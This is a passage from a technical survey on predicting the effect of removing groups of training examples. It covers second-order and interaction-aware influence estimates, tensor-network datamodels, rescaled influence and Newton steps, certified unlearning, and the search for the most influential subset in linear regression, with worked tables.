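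Their synthetic dataset had 10,000 points, five features and two classes. For random groups of up to 60% of the data, the second-order predictions stayed fairly close to the actual effects, while the first-order predictions were far off for the largest groups. Much of this improvement in the predicted size of the effect probably doesn't require a cross term. For a typical random group, dividing the ordinary influence estimate by 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the data removed, gives nearly the same prediction as the second-order method. At 60% removal, this division makes the estimate 2.5 times as large.

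That factor can't explain the MNIST results, because the researchers computed a separate correlation for each group size, and multiplying all the predictions for one size by the same number doesn't change their correlation. For random groups, the second-order estimate improved the correlation by more than 40% in almost every case once the groups exceeded 36% of the data, and by over 55% when they contained half of it. It made little difference for small random groups.

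For coherent groups on MNIST, which contained 100 to 3,500 images of one digit, the improvement was at least 15% at every size. This fits the theory, because examples of one digit can supply much of the curvature in some directions even when they are a small part of the dataset. MNIST has at least 5,000 images of each digit, so the researchers never deleted a whole class. The experiment shows that the cross term helps when removing part of a class, where the terms of the geometric series still shrink reasonably fast.

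The results were much worse for a neural network with two hidden layers, also trained on MNIST. For groups of 10% to 50% of the data, both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order estimate was only slightly better for both random and coherent groups.

Basu and colleagues suggest that removing a group changes a network too much for a local approximation to be accurate. The derivative may also have been inaccurate, because the Hessian of a network can have negative curvature and they added 0.01 to its diagonal to make it usable. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

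### Expanding the quantity of interest

An influence estimate makes two linear approximations. It extrapolates the parameters and then extrapolates f, the quantity of interest, from its gradient at the original parameters. Basu and colleagues correct the parameters and keep f linear. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order prediction of the parameters and expand f to second order:

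predicted effect on f = ∇fᵀu + ½ uᵀH_f u, with u = H⁻¹g

Here H_f is the Hessian of f. When f is quadratic, this equals the change in f at the predicted parameters, so the method is close to Koh and colleagues' advice to predict the parameters first and then compute the test loss.

A complete second-order expansion needs both corrections, since each one covers a part that the other omits. In the ridge example, let f be the loss ½(b − 1)² on a test example with target 1. The predicted and actual increases in loss are then:

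| Examples removed | Influence estimate | With curvature of f | With cross term for b | With both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0046 | 0.0055 | 0.0063 | 0.0098 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0109 | 0.0143 | 0.0178 | 0.4959 |

Even with both corrections, the prediction for the whole topic is too small by a factor of 28. Expanding f doesn't help if f is b, because H_f is then zero. H_f is also zero for test predictions in logistic regression, which are linear in the parameters, so the curvature of f can't explain the underestimation that Koh and colleagues found there.

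The curvature of f gives a simple measure of how two examples interact. Let u_i be the predicted change in the parameters from removing example i. The second term is half the sum of u_iᵀH_f u_j over all pairs. If f is a loss, a pair is redundant when u_iᵀH_f u_j is positive and complementary when it is negative. Heo and colleagues show that in binary logistic regression, examples with similar features are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. Features count as similar here if their inner product, weighted by H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹, is positive.

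They tested the estimate by retraining six combinations of dataset and model: a logistic regression, four small networks and a larger image network, ResNet-9. Each coherent group consisted of a randomly chosen example and the training examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. There were 50 groups per combination, usually with 400 examples each. Groups for the same dataset were all the same size, so differences in size couldn't produce a high rank correlation, the way they could in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

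The Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in average test loss was strong on MNIST but near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the curvature of f gave the best correlation in all six cases, with gains of up to 0.67. Part of the reason may be that f is the average loss, which training has already brought close to a minimum, so its gradient contains little information and its curvature matters more. The gain could be much smaller if f were a single prediction.

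Adding Basu and colleagues' cross term to the new term either barely changed the correlation or lowered it considerably. Heo and colleagues argue that a network's parameters need not change smoothly as the example weights change, which would make a second-order expansion of the parameters unreliable. However, they don't state which of the two published formulas they used for the cross term, and the formula in the main theorem has the wrong sign for removal. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence against the correctly signed version. The groups of 400 were also less than 1% of the image datasets, and similar examples probably remained, so the results provide little evidence about deleting a whole topic.

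In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) tested a similar quadratic term on language models with 50 million parameters. Their method scores each text using only the model's last layer and subtracts a penalty when the chosen texts push the model in similar directions. They tuned the weights of the penalty's components on separate development tasks. Across five question-answering benchmarks, the method's average rank correlation with retraining was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for the best additive method.

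The advantage depended on how much data they removed. The table gives the rank correlations on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Share of training data removed | Additive scores only | With interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 20% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 10% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 5% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 1% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Interactions should matter less for small removals, and the benefit of including them disappeared at 1%. But the additive scores ranked subsets poorly even at that size, so ignoring interactions can't be their only problem. The method also standardises each component before adding them, so the scores have no units and can rank possible deletions but not predict how much the loss will change.

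### Fitting interactions to retrained models

A datamodel is a function that predicts the outcome of training on any subset of the data. It is fitted to the results of many training runs and requires no derivative or Hessian. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* proposes a form of datamodel that can represent redundancy and complementarity among many groups of examples at once.

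The training data consist of d groups, and zⱼ is 1 if group j is present. A linear datamodel is a constant plus one score for each group. A datamodel with interactions can also contain products such as z₁z₂ or z₁z₂z₃, but there are 2ᵈ possible products. The tensor network avoids fitting them separately. In one version, the predicted outcome is a sum of R products:

Σᵣ (αᵣ₁ + βᵣ₁z₁)(αᵣ₂ + βᵣ₂z₂) … (αᵣ_d + βᵣ_d z_d)

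This version has only 2dR parameters, but each product can involve every group. Another version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group.

The main experiment used an artificial reasoning task. Each query gives a starting number and three relations, each of which adds a fixed amount modulo 31, and a small transformer has to work out the final number. There were 24 removable groups of training examples. For each type of query, these groups taught two of the three relations, and three groups supplied identical examples of each relation. Groups that teach the same relation are therefore redundant, while groups that teach different relations are complementary. If the model succeeds whenever it has seen both relations, its success is

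[1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)] × [1 − (1 − z₄)(1 − z₅)(1 − z₆)]

This expression includes interactions among all six groups when multiplied out, but a sum of four products represents it exactly. With 24 groups, a sum of four products has 192 parameters, while there are almost 17 million possible subsets of the groups.

The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on each of up to 1,024 random subsets and fitted several datamodels to the results. They tested the datamodels on new random subsets, on removing one group from the full data, and on removing all three suppliers of a relation. In the table, the error on random subsets is the mean squared error as a fraction of the variance, so always predicting the average would score about 1. The other errors are root-mean-square errors in the natural log of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

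| Datamodel fitted to 1,024 subsets | Error on random subsets | Error for one group | Error for all suppliers of a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 1.184 | 2.741 |
| Interactions of up to two groups | 0.348 | 0.962 | 2.125 |
| Interactions of up to three groups | 0.342 | 1.326 | 3.869 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.087 | 0.780 | 1.939 |
| Tensor network, tensor train | 0.071 | 0.559 | 1.395 |

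The tensor train had about half the linear datamodel's error when all the suppliers of a relation were removed, but its error of 1.395 still corresponds to a factor of four in the probability of the correct answer. A datamodel with interactions of up to three groups predicted random subsets much better than the linear one but did worse on these removals. One likely reason is that it had to extrapolate from random subsets, which contain about 12 of the 24 groups, to removals that leave 21.

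The choice of groups also made the task easier to learn. Each random subset included each group with probability one half, so one subset in eight lacked all three suppliers of a given relation. The datamodels could therefore learn from many training runs without that relation. If the 100 documents on a topic were sampled separately, a random half would almost never leave out all of them, as with the LDS. Treating the topic as a single group solves this, but the developer has to know the groups in advance.

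In a smaller version with 12 groups, two groups supplied each relation, and the researchers dropped duplicate examples before training. Removing any one group therefore left the training examples unchanged, so every leave-one-out effect was exactly zero. Adding these effects predicts zero effect for every joint removal, including those that remove both groups supplying a relation the model needs. Even exact measurements of single-group effects can therefore give no information about the effect of removing several groups together.

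The gains were smaller on more ordinary tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts linking people to sports and music, a single tensor network explained 67% of the variance in the results for new subsets, compared with 58% for a linear datamodel. On news classification with 128 training runs, the tensor train estimated the importance of individual groups slightly better than the other datamodels did, but simpler datamodels did better across the full range of budgets. The network's layout also matters. On the 24-group task, a tree-shaped tensor network had an error of 0.766 when predicting random subsets, which was worse than the linear datamodel.

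### The cost of giving up additivity

Methods with interactions need more computation or more storage than additive scores:

| Method | Preparation | Work for each new group |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | One linear solve for each f | Add the members' scores |
| Second-order group influence | The same | Another linear solve and a product with the group's Hessian |
| Interaction-aware influence | A vector for each training example | Add the members' vectors and multiply by the Hessian of f |
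| Tensor network datamodel | Hundreds of training runs | Evaluate the fitted function |

Basu and colleagues measured an average of 28.2 seconds for their estimate on MNIST and 16.7 seconds for the first-order estimate, so the extra time is moderate when there are only a few groups to check. In Heo and colleagues' method, most of the computation goes into the vectors. When choosing fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B from about 270,000 examples, they compressed the vectors, and the whole procedure took 31 GPU-hours. Additive selection took about as long, because accounting for interactions added only about 50 seconds for each target task.

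Fitted methods can require far more training. For *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on 10,000 different subsets to train a scorer for groups of texts. The scorer can evaluate new data with little compute. But they trained it by comparing pairs of subsets, so its scores are meant for ranking groups, not for predicting the size of an effect.

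When effects are not additive, an example no longer has a single score, because its contribution depends on which other examples are removed with it. The k examples with the largest individual effects may not form the most influential group of k. Basu and colleagues searched for influential groups by solving a relaxed quadratic optimisation problem, and found groups with larger predicted effects than groups of the top-scoring examples. They calculated these effects with their own second-order estimate and did not check them by retraining the model.

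## Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the Newton step came much closer to the results of retraining than the influence estimate did, but it takes a lot of computation and isn't additive. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a compromise, which is to compute a Newton step for removing each example on its own and then add up the steps for the group. As with ordinary influence estimates, one score per example is then enough to predict the effect of removing any group. The correction accounts for the curvature each example contributes by itself but ignores the overlap between the removed examples. It works well on many real datasets but fails almost completely when the removed group is a whole topic.

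### Leverage and the rescaling factor

In logistic regression, an example with features x and predicted probability ŷ adds ŷ(1 − ŷ)xxᵀ to the Hessian H. Its leverage is

h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) xᵀH⁻¹x

As in linear regression, h lies between 0 and 1. It is the example's share of the total curvature, including the penalty's, in the direction the example informs. An example has high leverage when its features are unusual and the model's prediction for it is uncertain. If h is close to 1, almost nothing else in the training data constrains the model in that direction.

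Without the example, the Hessian is H₋ = H − ŷ(1 − ŷ)xxᵀ. Multiplying this by H⁻¹x gives

H₋H⁻¹x = x − ŷ(1 − ŷ)x(xᵀH⁻¹x) = (1 − h)x, and therefore H₋⁻¹x = H⁻¹x / (1 − h)

The example's gradient is a multiple of x, so the Newton step for removing it is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h. The rescaled influence estimate for a group W adds up these single steps:

predicted change in the parameters = Σ H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), summed over the examples i in W

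Cook's formula for removing one data point from a linear regression contains the same factor. Computing a leverage requires multiplying the inverse Hessian by the example's features once, which added negligible running time in all the paper's experiments. The same shortcut works whenever each example adds a low-rank matrix to the Hessian.

The average leverage is at most d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples, so rescaling changes little when n is much larger than d. When d is close to n, a single example can easily have a leverage of one half, and rescaling then doubles its influence estimate.

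In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor for single removals. They prove that when n and d grow in proportion, the influence estimate equals 1 − h times the leave-one-out effect, plus an error that shrinks faster than the effect. They simulated logistic regression with twice as many features as training examples. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the average leverage was 0.69, so the influence estimate for an example with that leverage would be less than a third of the actual effect. The estimates still put about 94% of pairs of examples in the right order, and the correction raised this to nearly 100%. With a penalty strength of 10, the average leverage fell to about 0.05, and the estimates ranked the examples perfectly with or without the correction.

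Even in a convex model, an influence estimate can badly understate the effect of removing a single example. The estimate is the right size for most single removals only when the examples far outnumber the parameters or the penalty is strong.

### Tests on classifiers with frozen embeddings

To test the method on groups, the researchers trained logistic regressions on fixed features. For most datasets, these were frozen embeddings, the outputs of a pretrained network whose weights did not change. The Enron features were word counts.

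| Dataset | Task | Examples (n) | Features (d) | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Tell artificial from natural sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Tell cats from dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Tell cars from trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Detect spam email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Tell positive from negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 |

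The main comparison used the first five datasets, with a penalty weak enough that leverages could be large. The researchers removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, with 40 group sizes for each way of choosing a group. Some groups were random, some contained the examples nearest to a chosen one, either in a single feature or in overall distance, and others came from the examples with the largest predicted influence. After each removal, the researchers retrained the regression and measured the change in test predictions, test loss and loss on the full training set, including the removed examples.

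Rescaled influence was nearly always close to the actual effect and agreed with the Newton step. Ordinary influence usually underestimated the effect. The comparison is mostly visual, since the paper plots predicted against actual effects and gives no average error. The fit was worst on ESC-50, where rescaled influence still missed some effects.

On CatDog, ordinary influence also ranked groups in the wrong order for one of the measured quantities. Actual effects didn't consistently rise with predicted effects, because the relationship between them depended on how the groups were chosen. Koh and colleagues had needed synthetic data to produce this kind of ranking failure, but CatDog consists of ordinary photographs. Rescaled influence remained accurate for the same groups.

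These results help explain why influence estimates usually rank real groups well despite being too small, a question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverages, the rescaling multiplies all their scores by nearly the same number. The ordinary estimate is then close to a fixed fraction of the rescaled one, so it ranks groups correctly whenever the rescaled estimate is accurate. If one method of choosing groups favours high-leverage examples and another favours low-leverage ones, the fraction differs between their groups and the ranking can fail. This explanation works only for groups whose members overlap little, because otherwise the rescaled estimate is inaccurate.

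Two further experiments measured the change in training loss. In the first, the researchers took random subsamples of the IMDB reviews, which lowered n while d stayed at 512. The ordinary and rescaled estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than features. As the number of reviews fell, the ordinary estimate became increasingly inaccurate, while the rescaled one stayed much more accurate, despite visible errors on the smallest subsamples. The second experiment, on Dogfish, varied the penalty strength. The ordinary estimate was accurate only under a strong penalty, consistent with Koh and colleagues' results, while the rescaled estimate was accurate throughout.

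The paper also tests the removal of single examples. The researchers mislabeled a test photograph of a car or truck, added it to the training set, and predicted how removing it would change the model's score for that same photograph. Ordinary influence tended to understate the effect, which could lead someone searching for corrupted data to overlook the image. The rescaled predictions were much closer to the actual effect.

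In all of these tests, retraining changed only the logistic regression, not the network that produced the embeddings. The results therefore don't show the effect of removing the images from a network's own training data.

### Guarantees without strong convexity everywhere

In the 2025 experiments, the Newton step closely approximated retraining. Rubinstein and Hopkins later asked when this approximation is justified. Earlier guarantees required strong convexity, meaning curvature above some positive minimum, at every possible parameter value.

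In the usual proof, like that of Koh and colleagues, the gradient is small after a Newton step, so the minimum must be close. This inference requires enough curvature between the end of the step and the minimum, but the minimum's location is unknown, since the estimate is meant to find it. The simplest solution is to assume enough curvature everywhere.

Logistic regression without a penalty doesn't satisfy this assumption. An example's curvature is proportional to ŷ(1 − ŷ), which shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow and the model becomes more confident. A penalty guarantees some curvature everywhere, but the older bounds divide by the cube of its strength λ. Theory suggests that test loss is lowest when λ, per training example, is proportional to d/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the older bound on the error then grows like k²n/d² for a group of k examples, so the bound loosens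 as the dataset grows.

Their replacement examines only a region around the Newton step's endpoint, which anyone can compute without retraining. The region is a ball of radius r, or an ellipsoid if one measures distances differently in different directions. The theorem has three conditions:

- everywhere in the region, the remaining loss has curvature of at least 1/C in every direction
- along the straight line from the original parameters to the endpoint, the change in the Hessian, multiplied by the Newton step, has length at most B
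- the product BC is less than r

The remaining loss then has a local minimum within a distance BC of the endpoint.

The proof first bounds the gradient at the endpoint of the Newton step. This gradient would be zero if the Hessian were constant, so it comes entirely from the change in the Hessian and has length at most B. In any direction away from the endpoint, the slope of the loss therefore starts at −B or higher, and the curvature raises it by at least 1/C per unit of distance. The slope is positive beyond a distance of BC, so the lowest point in the region lies within BC of the endpoint.

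For a convex loss, a local minimum is also the global one, so the theorem bounds the distance from the Newton step to the retrained model. For a neural network, it proves only that some local minimum exists near the Newton step, and retraining could end up in a different one.

### Error rates for Newton steps and influence estimates

To compare the methods, Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out the theorem's quantities for logistic regression with independent Gaussian features. They assume the group size k and the dimension d are both much smaller than √n, and the best parameters have length of order one. The table shows how the parameter errors scale. The worst-case column gives the largest value over all groups of k examples.

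| Quantity | Random group | Worst-case group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the Newton step | √(kd)/n | (k + √(kd))/n |
| Error of the Newton step | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Gap between Newton step and influence estimate | (k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n² | (k² + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n² |

These rates leave out constants and powers of log n. The upper and lower bounds on the errors in the last two rows match up to these factors.

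The first row depends on how much the gradients in the group cancel. In a random group of k examples, the gradients point in many directions, and their sum has length about √(kd). An adversary can choose k examples whose gradients all have components of the same sign along one direction, which makes the sum grow in proportion to k.

The error of the Newton step is on the order of the step's length squared. This is because the step uses only the curvature at its starting point, and over a short distance the curvature changes in proportion to the distance.

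For the third row, the gap is H⁻¹H_W H₋⁻¹g, where H_W is the removed group's curvature and H₋ is the Hessian of the remaining data. Each inverse Hessian contributes a factor of 1/n, and H_W contributes at most about k + d. For a random group, the gradient g has length √(kd), and multiplying these factors gives the rate in the table.

Suppose there are a million training examples and 100 parameters, and a random group of four examples is removed. The rates then give a Newton step of length 2 × 10⁻⁵, with an error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The Newton step differs from the influence estimate by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, five times the Newton step's error. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful. Still, the older bound, k²n/d², would be 1,600 here, even though the parameter vector has a length of around one.

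For random groups, the Newton step has the clearest advantage when k and d are very different. When k and d are equal, the two rates are of the same order. For worst-case groups, the Newton step has a clear advantage when k is much smaller than d, but when k is much larger than d, both rates are about k²/n², so the theory doesn't show that the Newton step is better.

The influence estimate is also very accurate in this example, since a gap of 2 × 10⁻⁹ is only 0.01% of the Newton step's length. In this setting, the relative gap between the two methods is at most of order (k + d)/n for every group, which is small because k and d are much smaller than √n.

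The reason is that, with independent Gaussian features, each direction gets its curvature from a large share of the n examples, so no group of k examples can supply more than about (k + d)/n of the curvature in any direction. But the examples in a coherent topic can be the only ones that supply curvature in their direction. In the one-parameter ridge example, 100 topic examples out of 10,000 supply ten elevenths of the curvature for b. The theorem's "worst-case" group is the worst only among examples drawn from one well-spread distribution, and it is much milder than a deleted topic.

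Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups hold until k and d reach a constant fraction of n. For worst-case groups, they expect an extra Newton error of order k²d^(3/2)/n³, because an adversary could push the step towards one remaining example with an unusually large third derivative.

### Doubly rescaled influence

The same paper compares rescaled influence with the Newton step. For worst-case groups, the two differ by at most order (k² + kd)/n², which is no larger than the Newton step's error. Rescaled influence is therefore nearly as accurate as the Newton step in this setting.

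The rescaled influence function is less accurate for large random groups. Removing a random tenth of the data lowers the curvature by about a tenth in every direction, but each example's leverage accounts only for that example's own curvature. The remaining error includes a term of order k^(3/2)d^(1/2)/n². When k is much larger than d, this term is as large as the error of ordinary influence.

Doubly rescaled influence corrects this with one more factor:

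predicted change in the parameters = n/(n − k) × Σ H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

The second-order estimate also included this division by one minus the fraction of examples removed. The division reduces the difference from the Newton step to order kd/n² for random groups and keeps it at most of order (k² + kd)/n² for worst-case groups. The per-example scores remain additive, with a multiplier that depends only on the group's size. The multiplier is close to 1 for small removals, such as 1.05 when 5% of the data is removed.

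Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the four estimates on 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 Gaussian features and on frozen embeddings of IMDB reviews. They removed random groups of increasing size and measured the distance between the predicted and retrained parameters, weighted by how much each difference changes the scores of the training examples. In both experiments, the Newton step and doubly rescaled influence were far more accurate than ordinary and singly rescaled influence, especially when the removed groups were large.

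The synthetic experiment lies outside the range that the theorems cover, since the model had 512 features and √65,536 is 256. It therefore gives some support to the conjecture about larger d. But the researchers removed only random groups, so neither experiment tests the extra factor on coherent groups.

### Rescaling the removal of a whole topic

In the ridge example, the removed examples overlap completely because all 100 topic examples affect the same parameter b. Each contributes 1 to the total curvature of 110, so each has a leverage of 1/110 and the rescaling factor is 110/109, or about 1.009. For doubly rescaled influence, suppose that the topic examples are part of the dataset of 10,000 and that the other examples in it have no effect on b.

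| Topic examples removed | Influence estimate | Rescaled | Doubly rescaled | Newton step and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.0083 | −0.0083 | −0.0083 | −0.0091 |
| 50 | −0.0413 | −0.0417 | −0.0419 | −0.0758 |
| 100 | −0.0826 | −0.0834 | −0.0842 | −0.9091 |

For the whole topic, rescaling changes the predicted effect from −0.0826 to −0.0834, but the actual effect is −0.909. The second factor changes the prediction only to −0.0842, because 100 examples are 1% of the dataset.

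Because the loss is quadratic, the rescaled estimate here is exactly the sum of the 100 leave-one-out effects.

The correction also gets weaker as the topic gets larger. With the same penalty and m topic examples, each example has leverage 1/(m + 10), while removing the whole topic has an effect 1 + m/10 times the influence estimate. The rescaling factor should match this ratio. Both are 1.1 for one example, but for ten examples the rescaling factor is 1.05 and the correct factor is 2. For a thousand they are 1.001 and 101. Each added example makes the others more replaceable, which lowers their leverage, while the error from adding up separate effects grows.

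The second-order correction in the previous section's series has one term for every ordered pair of removed examples. Rescaling keeps only the terms that pair an example with itself. With 100 identical examples, it keeps 100 of the 10,000 terms.

The theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* has an assumption that concerns exactly these missing terms. For two different examples i and j, the overlap of their curvatures is

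√(ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ)) √(ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)) |xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ|

Pairing an example with itself in this formula gives its leverage. Let δ be the largest overlap between two different examples, and R the largest rescaling factor 1/(1 − h). The theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step by a quantity proportional to k², which is small when examples barely overlap. It applies only to groups of size

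k ≤ 1/(2δR)

When features are random and there are somewhat more examples than features, δ is roughly √d/n, so k can go up to about n/√d. For the IMDB data, with 40,000 examples and 512 features, this limit is roughly 1,800 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the paper's calculation, Giordano and colleagues' earlier guarantee for ordinary influence extends only to about n/d², which is less than one example here.

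For the topic examples, δ is 1/110 and R is 110/109, so the limit is 54 examples and the theorem doesn't apply to removing all 100. Its bound is also loose for smaller groups of this kind, and at 50 examples the rescaled estimate is little more than half the actual effect.

The accurate results for clustered groups on real data don't contradict this. Those groups made up at most 5% of the training set, and each embedding had hundreds or thousands of features, so even neighbouring photographs probably differed in many directions. Examples similar to the removed ones also remained in the data, as they did for many of Koh and colleagues' groups.

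### The cost of Newton steps

The Newton step is exact in the ridge example, but it requires a new inverse Hessian for every group. Inverting a dense d × d Hessian takes on the order of d³ operations. For the 2,048 features of the image datasets, that is about nine billion operations per group, which an ordinary computer can handle for a few groups. A model with a million parameters would require 10¹⁸ operations per group, and storing its Hessian would take a trillion numbers.

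Two common methods reduce the work. In logistic regression, removing an example changes the Hessian by a rank-one matrix, so if k is smaller than d, one can update the existing inverse by solving a system of k equations. The conjugate gradient method instead finds H₋⁻¹g without forming the Hessian, by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H₋, and each multiplication takes a pass over the remaining data. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, found that Newton steps computed this way took much less work than gradient-based updates, especially when the curvature varied widely between directions. With either method, a developer who wants to compare thousands of possible deletions has to repeat the calculation for each one.

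One Newton step may also be too few. In certified removal, a form of unlearning with a formal guarantee, the developer adds random noise to the updated parameters so that nobody can reliably tell the result from a retrained model with the same kind of noise. The noise has to mask the approximation error, so a less accurate update needs more noise, which makes the model less useful. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied models whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. They showed that one Newton step is not enough to remove even a single example, but two steps are enough.

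This conclusion depends on the definition of the guarantee. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) uses a different definition, suited to Gaussian noise, and proves that one Newton step is enough in the same high-dimensional setting. The two results therefore differ on how much noise is needed to hide the error of one step, and neither implies that a single step predicts retraining badly.

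Another option is to repeat the Newton steps as the data shrinks. Shang and colleagues analyse a model that receives deletion requests one at a time, up to any fixed fraction of the dataset. Each update starts from the previous model and uses the curvature of the remaining data, so the method follows the curved path that an influence estimate approximates with a straight line. One Newton step per deletion is enough if the developer may keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the model and certifies each published version separately. Certifying the whole sequence together takes two steps per deletion. Without the noise-free copy, separate certification takes two steps and joint certification takes three, because the noise in each published model carries over into the next update.

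These results hold for strongly convex models under statistical assumptions about the data, and the computation grows with the number of deletions. Deleting 10,000 documents on a topic one by one would take at least 10,000 Newton steps, each of which requires solving a separate linear system. For a convex model, retraining once without the documents could easily take less compute.

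## Searching for the most influential group in linear regression

An analyst who wants to know which training data produced a result has to find the examples to remove, usually with the same influence scores, whereas in a deletion request they are already specified. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, define the problem as finding the group of at most k training examples whose removal most increases a quantity of interest f. Trying every group is impractical even for small datasets. With 100 examples and k = 10, it would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group.

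First-order influence estimates are additive, so taking the k examples with the highest positive scores gives the group of that size with the largest predicted effect. But linear extrapolation is often least reliable for the groups that change the model most, which are the ones the search is meant to find.

### Auditing published results by dropping data

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) used this shortcut to check published findings in economics. Its audit tests whether dropping a small share of the data, typically under 1%, would overturn a study's conclusion. It scores each data point by its estimated effect on the quantity that decides the conclusion, such as the sign of a coefficient, then selects the highest-scoring points until the predicted change is large enough. The analyst then reruns the regression once without those points.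 If the conclusion changes, the study is fragile, even if the scores were inaccurate.

One of the studies, a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, estimated that access to loans changed business profits by −$4.55 per two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. One household had a score of 4.95, so removing it was predicted to raise the estimate to +$0.40, and rerunning the regression without it gave +$0.4. Removing 15 households gave +$7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, a statistically significant result of the opposite sign.

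The scores were accurate here because no household had much leverage. The regression only compares two group averages, so a household's leverage is one divided by the size of its group. In simulated regressions with 5,000 data points, the estimates were also very accurate when the audit removed less than 2.5% of the data.

A larger sample doesn't protect a study's result against the removal of a fixed percentage of its data. Broderick and colleagues show that if the scores follow a normal distribution, the predicted effect of dropping the top-scoring 1% is about 0.0266 times the noise in the data, whatever the sample size. The margin of error in a 95% confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, because random errors average out. It is 1.96/√N times the same noise, or 0.0153 times for 16,500 households and 0.002 times for a million. Some of the findings that Broderick and colleagues checked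 still held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) points out that the same audit can trace a prediction to its training data. The analyst replaces the coefficient with the model's prediction for a new example and looks for the smallest group whose removal would significantly shift that prediction.

### Why the top-scoring examples can be the wrong group

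Hu and colleagues prove that sorting examples by influence can fail to find the most influential group even in ordinary linear regression. In the simplest case, only one example is removed, and sorting fails because the influence estimate leaves out the factor 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. An example with a score of 3 and leverage 0.5 has an actual effect of 6, while one with a score of 4 and leverage 0.1 has an actual effect of about 4.4, so sorting by score puts them in the wrong order.

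Correcting each score for leverage gives the exact leave-one-out effects, but sorting by these can fail too. One reason is the extra effect of removing redundant examples together, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. They illustrate it with two clusters of points, one with large residuals (distances from the fitted line) and one with high leverage. The following dataset has the same structure. It fits a line through the origin, y = bx, to 24 examples:

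- two copies of A, with x = 6 and y = 6.5
- two copies of B, with x = 2 and y = 5
- twenty other examples, with x = 1 and y = 0.1

The fitted slope is exactly 1. Suppose the analyst wants the two examples whose removal lowers it the most.

| Removed | Influence estimate | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Actual fall in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| One B | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
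| Both As | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.214 |
| Both Bs | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| One A and one B | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.150 |

Both kinds of score select the two Bs, but removing the two As has a much larger effect. If only one A is removed, the other keeps the line almost in place. Hu and colleagues show that removing c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy. Each A has a leverage of 0.36, so removing both has 4.6 times the effect of removing one.

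The opposite failure is cancellation, in which removing another example undoes part of the effect even though its own score is positive. This requires at least two coefficients. Suppose a model with no intercept is fit to four training examples with two features each. It predicts −3 for a test example with features (1, 3), and the analyst wants to raise that prediction.

| Example | Features | Target | Leave-one-out effect on the prediction |
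|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Q | (0, 1) | 0 | −4 |
| R | (1, 0) | 1 | +0.33 |
| S | (1, 1) | −2 | +3.5 |

S and R have the highest scores, but removing both raises the prediction by only 3, less than removing S alone. R pulls the first coefficient up. While S is in the data, this makes the second coefficient fall, and R lowers the prediction because the test example gives the second coefficient three times as much weight. Without S, the second coefficient no longer falls, so R raises the prediction. The best pair to remove is S and P, which raises the prediction by 4, although removing P alone has no effect.

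For some choices of f, the scores contain no information. Hu and colleagues note that if f is the training loss, its gradient is zero at the fitted parameters, so every example gets a score of zero.

### Rescoring after each removal

An adaptive search removes the example with the highest score, refits the model and rescores the remaining examples, repeating until it has removed k examples. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2021) proposed algorithms of this kind for linear models in which influential points hide one another. In the four-example dataset, the adaptive search first removes S. The new scores are −0.5 for R and +0.5 for P, so it removes P next and finds the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that the adaptive search handles cancellation between two examples in their setting if the most influential single example belongs to the best pair.

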